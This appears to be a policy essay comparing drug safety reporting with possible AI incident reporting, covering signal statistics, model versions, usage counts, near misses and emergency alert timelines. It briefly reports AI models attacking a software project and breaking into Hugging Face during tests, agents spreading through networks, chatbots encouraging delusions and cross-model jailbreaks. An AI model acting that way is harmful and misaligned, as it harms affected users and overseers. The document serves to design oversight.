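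Even with all this, the reports couldn't show how many delusions the chatbot caused. If 2 in 10,000 people developed delusions each year regardless of chatbot use, 20,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would develop them each year even if it caused none. Rofecoxib's link to heart attacks was hard to detect for the same reason. A log can show that a chatbot encouraged a belief, but not whether the user would have become ill anyway. Researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use the chatbot to find that out.

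Another weakness is that a person with a delusion is unlikely to report it as one. The system would depend on relatives and doctors, and many of them would complain to the company, if they complained at all. Wei and Heim cite a European survey of people who had problems with products: 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a public authority. If the chatbot's owner had built it on another company's model, that company might never hear of the case. An AI law could require app companies to pass serious cases on to the model's developer, as American drug distributors can pass theirs to the licence holder.

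### One event and no patient

In July 2026, an AI model acted against a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates such models. The institute says no harm resulted.

Most of this would fit on the form, because the institute knew which model it was testing and could supply logs and a narrative. But there was no patient and no harm, so there was nothing to enter as a reaction. Even if the database accepted the report, statistical analysis would not flag a single case, and it would be unreasonable to wait for two more such events.

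An event like this needs investigators who can examine the logs, the model and the design of the test. They can learn more by replaying the scenario, as the institute did, than by waiting for further reports. On this point, Ansari's preference for aviation is convincing. The same investigators could keep a shared list of unusual single events, short enough to read in full. If five developers each had one similar event, a reader would probably notice the pattern, but a search for disproportionate reporting might not detect it.

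Such investigations are expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling compulsory reports of cyberattacks will cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. The FDA's seven databases cost about $37 million a year. The two figures cover different work, but they suggest governments could afford to collect a great many AI reports and investigate only a few in depth.

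The July case was also unusually easy to report, because the institute was running the model itself. If an unknown AI agent attacked a software project, the volunteers who maintain the project might not know which model was behind it. Their report would have no suspect product, so it wouldn't be valid under the drug rules.

The developer might not know either. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that companies that supply agents may not be able to see what those agents do downstream. It proposes tools that would let agents collect information about incidents and file reports themselves, with filters to limit spurious reports. An agent could usefully report what another agent did, but relying on one to report its own misconduct would be risky.

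### One fault, every user and many versions

A faulty update can reach every user of an AI model on the same day, while a drug reaches patients one prescription at a time. This helps detection, because a popular model should produce enough cases for statistical analysis very soon. Among 100 million users, a failure that affects 1 in 10,000 would affect about 10,000 people. Even so, people may not be able to act on the reports in time.

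A fault that many companies' models share is harder to detect with these statistics. Bommasani and colleagues note that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, often work on several companies' models. Suppose every chatbot were equally likely to encourage delusions, and delusions made up 3% of the reports on each. Each would have a proportional reporting ratio of 1 compared with the other chatbots, so none would stand out. AI analysts would have to watch whether delusions made up a growing share of reports over time, or compare chatbots with other kinds of software, as drug analysts can compare a class of similar drugs with other kinds of medicine.

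Developers also change their products far more often than drug companies do. If the 30 reports of delusions were spread over 15 versions of the chatbot, two per version, no version would have enough reports to be flagged. Grouping the versions would bring the count back to 30. But if one version were much worse than the rest, grouping would hide it, just as grouping cough syrups by their active ingredient can hide a poisoned batch. The database should record both the model family and the exact version, and analysts should search at both levels.

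A developer may also retire a version before anyone has finished investigating it. The AI Act limits changes to a system only until the provider has told the authorities, so it would help to also require developers to keep a working copy of any version named in a serious report.

### Counting the users

Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage figures first among the unsolved problems with their proposal. Drug reporting also lacks usage figures and is still useful, so this is a poor reason to reject the comparison.

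It does limit what the reports can show. If the invented chatbot had 10 million users, the method that Caster, Norén and Edwards devised for drugs would put the risk of a delusion between 3 and 30,000 per million users. Even the upper limit may be too low, because people are probably less likely to report their own delusions than other harms.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that analysts first write down exactly whom and what they are counting. In their work on chatbots and self-harm, they compare the harmful conversations only with those in which an American user sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. This is much better than comparing them with all users or all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with the subject. If experts can't narrow an estimate to within a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues would not give one. The range for the invented chatbot spans a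 factor of 10,000, which is far too wide by that standard.

Self-driving cars are an exception because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions. The state also has records of the miles driven, so anyone can calculate collisions per mile. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check what they could learn from the AI Incident Database. The database held 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. More than half of the months had none, and the average reporting delay was 170 days.

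Abraham and colleagues had no such records for deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio of real people. They instead estimated use from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving older bookmarks less weight. This estimate is very rough because people can bookmark a program without using it, and fraudsters can use a commercial service instead.

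AI developers could measure use much better than drug companies can. A drug company knows how many packets it has sold, but not how many patients took the tablets. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can count the accounts and conversations for each version. If a law required developers to give regulators those figures every month, AI reporting would have a direct count of use, which drug reporting has always lacked. The figures would still leave out models that people download and run themselves.

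### Near misses and deliberate misuse

The drug chain mostly handles harm that has already happened, but near misses are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. At those proportions, a system that accepted every incident would receive roughly five times as many reports as one that accepted only harmful incidents.

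The extra reports would be useful for learning, and Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely used system for collecting them. Many industries collect reports of near misses and harm in the same system. An AI database could too, as long as the form distinguished the two and analysts counted them separately. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary, and experts agree that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished for it. Aviation is a more useful model here than drug reporting, since pilots have sent in such reports for decades.

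Deliberate misuse fits the drug chain worst. Wei and Heim mention an AI-assisted fraud that cost its victim $25.6 million. The criminals won't report such a fraud, and the victim usually can't say which model they used, so the report would again lack a suspect product. The model may also have worked as its developer intended.

Trends in misuse are also harder to interpret, because criminals, unlike drugs, change their behaviour when a regulator issues a warning. If reports about one model fell, criminals might have given up or switched to another model. Police and cybersecurity agencies are better placed to find out which. But victims shouldn't have to work out which agency to contact. Wei and Heim describe an American centre that takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through a single contact point and passes each to the right agency. An AI incident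 reporting system could do the same.

### Trade secrets and details that help attackers

Ana's report includes the name and dose of her tablet but not how the company makes it. A report about the invented chatbot could likewise include the version and settings but not the training data. Trade secrets are therefore a weak objection to ordinary case reports. They matter more when investigators examine a single event, because they may need to know how the developer built the model.

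Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies give sensitive information to the government in confidence, and that agencies then share anonymised findings with other developers. This could work for lessons from an investigation. But pooled case reports would be of little use without the model's name, because nobody could compare one model with another. AI databases should name the model and keep the people involved anonymous, as drug databases do with products and patients.

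People who report on their own employer need protection too. Wei and Heim found that fear of reprisal is a main reason individuals stay silent. But fully anonymous reports are hard to follow up because the investigator has nobody to ask. A confidential system, in which only the organisation receiving the report knows who sent it, would usually be the better compromise.

A more serious difference from drug reports is that AI incident reports could help attackers. A poisoner would gain little from reading that a tablet inflamed Ana's liver. But if a report quotes the exact prompt that made a model help plan an attack, any reader could try it, perhaps on several companies' models. Sending that report to every member country, as the WHO programme does with its signals, would be reckless.

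Cybersecurity has a partial solution, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend for AI. Whoever finds a weakness gives the details to the companies that can fix it before publishing them. In the meantime, the public can have a general description of the risk. But developers can't always fix an AI model as cleanly as ordinary software. Wei and Heim point out that a model's failures are probabilistic, so a change may make a failure rarer without removing it. Publishing the prompt that triggers the failure may therefore never become safe.

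An AI version of E2B would therefore need two narratives, one shared with every member and one restricted to the developer and a few investigators. Almost all of the sister's report about the secret code could go in the shared narrative once her brother's personal details were removed. For an attack on a software project, most of the useful detail would have to go in the restricted narrative.

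## Where the chain is too slow for an AI emergency

VigiBase is useful for harms that build up over months and years. An AI emergency, such as an agent breaking into one company's network after another, could be over before a national centre sends its next quarterly batch of reports. But some of the reasons the drug chain is slow would not apply to AI.

### A time budget

The table estimates the time from a patient's reaction to a regulator's decision when the report goes through a national centre and VigiBase. The fastest figures assume that everyone acts at once on a single convincing case. "Measured" figures were recorded in a real case, "legal" figures are limits set by law or official guidance, and "assumed" figures are estimates made for this comparison.

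| Stage | Fastest | Typical |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness (from the harm to a valid report) | 1 day (assumed) | 30 days (assumed) |
| Company filing | 1 day (assumed) | 15 days (legal) |
| National processing | 1 day (assumed) | 15 days (legal, in the EU) |
| Transfer to VigiBase | 1 day (assumed) | 45 days (assumed, for quarterly batches) |
| Accumulation of reports | None (assumed) | 125 days (measured, for one vaccine) |
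| Review | 2 days (measured) | 240 days (90 assumed, 150 legal) |
| Action | 1 day (measured) | 60 days (assumed) |
| Total | 7 days | 530 days |

The measured figures come from the chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq. France's health authority advised suspending it for older people two days after the health ministry heard of the cases, and the ministry announced the change a day later. The 125 days ran from the first serious American report to the fourth. A typical review consists of an average 90-day wait for Uppsala's six-monthly screen plus the 150 days European regulators allow to confirm and assess a signal.

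The typical total is very rough. In the United States, the last three stages took 294 days for Ixchiq, compared with 425 in the table. The filing figure is also a limit, not an average. The European Medicines Agency could supply a better figure. It sends each company a monthly count of how many days its reports took, according to its *Compliance notifications explanation and Q&A* (2025), but its annual report gives only the share that met the deadline.

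Filing, national processing and transfer take up only 75 of the 530 days. If reports moved from the company to VigiBase instantly, the typical total would still be 455 days.

### Which stage fails first

If an AI agent breaks into a company's network and the number of compromised networks then doubles every six hours, 16 are compromised after one day and 4,096 after three. Even the seven-day version of the chain would be too slow. The first stage to fail is awareness. If the victims can't tell which model is behind the break-in, they can't make a valid report, so the 15-day reporting period never starts.

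Suppose a faulty update makes a popular chatbot recommend dangerous doses, harming 1,000 people a day for ten days. Users complain on the first day, so awareness causes no delay, and there are enough cases for a statistical signal within minutes. Company filing is the first step to fail, because a developer with 15 days to report could lawfully file five days after the last person was harmed. The developer can withdraw the update without asking anyone, so an alert to others matters mainly if the developer is slow to recognise the fault or other companies' models share it.

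Chatbots that encourage delusions would do their harm over months, which gives the chain much more time. Reports could arrive and accumulate soon enough to be useful, but review would be the first stage to prove too slow. If a developer replaced its model every two months, a 240-day review would end four models later, and someone would have to check whether the finding still applied.

### Delays that software can cut

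*Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (CIOMS, 2025), by experts from regulators, companies and universities, contains the best evidence on how much time software could save. It includes examples of AI at several stages of drug safety work.

In one small trial, a drug company used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to extract case facts from the original documents. Four experienced staff processed cases either by hand or with fields the model had already filled in. Using the model saved about 39% of the time, or 20 minutes a case. On average, staff had to correct only 2.4 of the 69.4 items it extracted. Current models would probably do better.

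Saving 20 minutes a case could matter a great deal if thousands of reports arrived at once, though it hardly matters when the limit is 15 days. The trial's figures imply that a case takes about 51 minutes by hand and 31 with the model. At those rates, 100 people working eight hours a day would need almost 11 days to process 10,000 reports by hand, and six and a half days with the model.

Translation can also take a lot of work, about half the effort of processing foreign-language reports at one company. An AI translation tool cut translation work by about 30% in its first language, Portuguese, which would save roughly 15% of the total effort on a report like Ana's. CIOMS says people now correct fewer than 10% of the tool's translations, though they still check every one. In an emergency, it would make sense to send the machine translation immediately, labelled as unchecked, and correct it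 later.

Duplicate detection is already largely automatic. One drug regulator, which CIOMS doesn't name, has used software to screen more than 30 million reports, and about 8,000 new ones arrive every day. People can't check all the results, and the regulator has no solid plan for quality control yet. It also hasn't investigated how removing duplicates affects the search for safety signals. This gap is serious because Uppsala's old program wrongly matched many African reports as duplicates.

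Software can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. In a test on the migraine drug galcanezumab, researchers used a program to find reports in which another medicine might explain the reaction. They estimated that this would cut the cases needing a manual check by 15% to 26%, depending on the comparison drug. In another test, a language model turned plain-English questions into database queries so that safety staff wouldn't have to wait for technical colleagues. It succeeded 78% of the time when it had a document explaining the database and 8% when it had only the database's structure.

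The transfer to VigiBase could be automated without AI. EudraVigilance already reroutes companies' reports to national authorities, including 287,551 on marketed medicines in 2025, according to EMA. A national centre's software could similarly forward each report to Uppsala as soon as it was complete. Screening could also be more frequent. EMA produced just over half of its statistical reports in 2025 on a monthly schedule, and a computer could run them daily, although more tests would produce more false flags.

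If filing, national processing and transfer each took a day and the computer screened continuously, the typical total would fall from 530 days to 368.

### Delays that software can't cut

Software can't shorten the wait for similar cases to occur. For a rarely used drug, three similar cases may take months to appear. A fault in a popular AI model could produce thousands in a day, so this wait, one of the longest delays for drugs, could be one of the shortest for AI. But that speed doesn't help with a single unusual event, which may never be followed by a similar one.

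Judging cause is harder to speed up. In another of CIOMS's examples, researchers trained a model on 50,000 cases from a drug company's files and tested it on 20,000 more. It identified 90% of the cases that the company's experts had attributed to the drug, and the experts agreed with 78% of its attributions. These figures measure only agreement with the experts. If the experts had been too lenient towards the company's drugs, the model would have learned the same bias. An AI developer that automated judgments about its own products would have the same problem.

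Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, explained why their agency, the FDA, couldn't fully automate these judgements. Assessors repeatedly weigh the timing of a reaction against other possible explanations, and nobody had described this process precisely enough for a computer to follow. That is less of an obstacle now, because language models can work from examples and general instructions. But even a better model can't fill in missing data, such as the result of a blood test the hospital never did.

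A developer that can replay an AI incident may find the cause within hours, so it would be foolish to allow the five months that a drug assessment can take.

Institutions and governments take time to agree, for different reasons. The group behind the CIOMS report first met in May 2022 and published it on 4 December 2025, according to CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*. The group had to agree only on principles, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime. Governments also have conflicting interests, which faster computers won't resolve. An emergency channel therefore has to send the warning before everyone agrees on the cause.

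### Alarms for epidemics and nuclear accidents

Under WHO's International Health Regulations, governments must assess whether an outbreak or other urgent health event has a serious impact, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, and could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notification. But the government has up to 48 hours to assess the event, and the 24 hours start only after that assessment, so a notification can take three days without breaking the rules.

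Only governments can make these formal notifications. WHO can also act on news stories and other unofficial reports by asking the government concerned to verify them, and the government must give an initial reply within 24 hours.

WHO needed this second route at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 it learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a public notice by the city's health commission. It asked China for information the next day, and China provided it on 3 January. WHO's emergency committee was divided when it met later that month, and WHO didn't declare an international emergency until 30 January. In the West African Ebola epidemic, most of the delay came after the notification. WHO knew of the outbreak in Guinea by late March 2014 but didn't declare an emergency until 8 August.

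The nuclear rules are a response to the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear power station had detected the fallout. The disaster pushed governments to adopt the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident that September, five months after the explosion, which is very fast for a treaty.

The convention applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The responsible government must notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It must first report what happened, when and where, then send further details, such as the cause and the likely path of the release, as they become available.

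In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government admitted releasing it. The measurements pointed to the southern Urals, and Russia denied responsibility. The amounts over Europe were too small to endanger health, so it is debatable whether the convention required a notification. The convention's weakness is that the government that would have to admit to an accident is also the first to judge whether it is serious enough to report.

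Neighbouring countries can measure the radiation from an accident themselves, but the evidence of an AI incident may exist only in the logs of the developer and the victim. If governments alone could send AI alerts, the people who knew most about an incident would have to persuade an official before anyone else heard about it.

### An alert first and a full report later

A reporting system for AI incidents could copy the nuclear convention's sequence of a short warning followed by details, but accept warnings from more people. Developers, victims, security firms and government testers could all send warnings to a desk staffed day and night. Senders would describe what was happening, when it started and whether it seemed to be spreading, and leave contact details. They wouldn't have to identify the model, prove the cause or report an injured person. The full case report would follow within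 15 days under the same case number. If a warning proved wrong, the desk would tell everyone who had received it.

Drug law already sets shorter deadlines for some cases. According to the European Medicines Agency, the deadline for reporting an unexpected reaction that kills or threatens life in an EU clinical trial is seven days instead of 15. American trials have the same limit. For AI incidents, Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity, and California's SB 53 sets a 24-hour limit for imminent danger.

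An emergency alert should depend on whether the incident could spread or recur, with serious consequences, before the full report arrives, not on severity alone. If an AI system contributes to a death in circumstances that can't recur, the report is no more urgent on the first day than on the tenth. A break-in that has hurt nobody but doubles in size every six hours is far more urgent.

In the invented example, suppose a hospital's security staff notice the break-in after six hours, when the agent is in two networks. They alert the desk two hours later. The desk passes the technical details to the main AI developers, who search their logs. One of them finds the agent's account and closes it at hour 12, when the agent is in four networks. If the hospital had taken the full three days that the health rules allow, the agent would have been in 8,192 networks by the time the desk received the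 alert.

### False alarms

Most alerts would probably be false alarms. Even in drug safety, where assessors have more time, only about one in 36 potential signals that EMA reviews reaches its safety committee.

Whether frequent false alarms are acceptable depends on what an alert requires developers to do. Suppose one alert in 20 is real and each one makes ten developers spend five hours searching their logs. Finding one real emergency would then take only 1,000 hours of work. But if every alert forced developers to shut down a model with 100 million users, they would soon challenge the system in court. An alert should therefore require developers to search their logs and reply, but not to shut anything down until they have found a problem.

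News coverage alone would be a poor reason to send an alert. Abraham and colleagues compared self-driving car incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database with California's collision records and found only a weak correlation between the monthly counts (0.12). The desk would also have to verify who was sending an alert, because a competitor or an attacker could send a false one to cause disruption.

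### Governments that hold back

Governments sometimes have good reason to fear reporting. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. With AI, a government may also want to protect an important company or conceal what its security services are doing.

If companies and victims could send alerts themselves, a government couldn't block them just by staying silent, though it could make sending them illegal. Companies have their own reasons to keep quiet, so the law shouldn't treat an alert as an admission of fault, just as American law doesn't treat a drug report as one. The desk should also be able to demand answers, as WHO can. But China took two days to reply about Wuhan despite a 24-hour limit, and WHO can't fine a government that misses the limit.

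### A major country outside the system

An emergency channel can also lose a member it depends on. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026) reports that when the US government announced it was leaving WHO, it also said it wouldn't be bound by the revised health regulations, which took effect in September 2025. The United States had been WHO's largest donor, supplying 15.6% of its revenue in 2022–2023. WHO cut almost 3,000 jobs, or 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025.

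The absence of the United States would weaken an AI alert system even more, because so many leading developers are American. The system could still get reports from some of them through other countries' laws. The EU requires drug companies that sell there to report serious reactions from anywhere in the world, and it could require the same of AI developers. This would work less well for models that a company hasn't released, like those that broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests. It would also fail if American law prohibited the company from sharing the information.

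Governments could also agree to share information directly. KFF reports that the United States has been exploring such agreements to get information about disease outbreaks. They would be better than nothing for AI, but a country without one might hear about an emergency too late. Any central desk should also avoid depending on one large donor, perhaps by charging developers a fee.

### When nobody can stop the harm

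WHO can't force a country to follow its emergency recommendations, and the IAEA can't shut down a reactor. An AI alert desk would probably have no more power, so it would depend on developers and national authorities to act. That may be enough for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can close an account or withdraw an update.

Abraham and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing self-driving cars with deepfakes. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its tests. No company could stop deepfakes in the same way, because people had already copied the software thousands of times. Faster reports would hardly have helped, since the median delay in reporting deepfake incidents to the AI Incident Database has been one day since 2021. Yet Abraham and colleagues estimate, using a rough measure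 of use, that the risk rose in March 2022 and remained high for the next 43 months.

The study found a drop in risk after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but no clear benefit from later laws and international declarations. The database had few deepfake incidents in 2020, so this is weak evidence about the policy's effect. Still, a platform can plausibly limit the spread of a fake video even when nobody can withdraw the software that made it.

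An AI model is hard to recall once people have downloaded it, but an alert can still help potential victims protect themselves. Although Sweden couldn't stop the radioactive release from Chernobyl, it could keep dairy cows off contaminated grass. Similarly, a bank that learns how an AI agent is getting into other banks can fix the same weakness in its own network, even if nobody knows who is running the agent.
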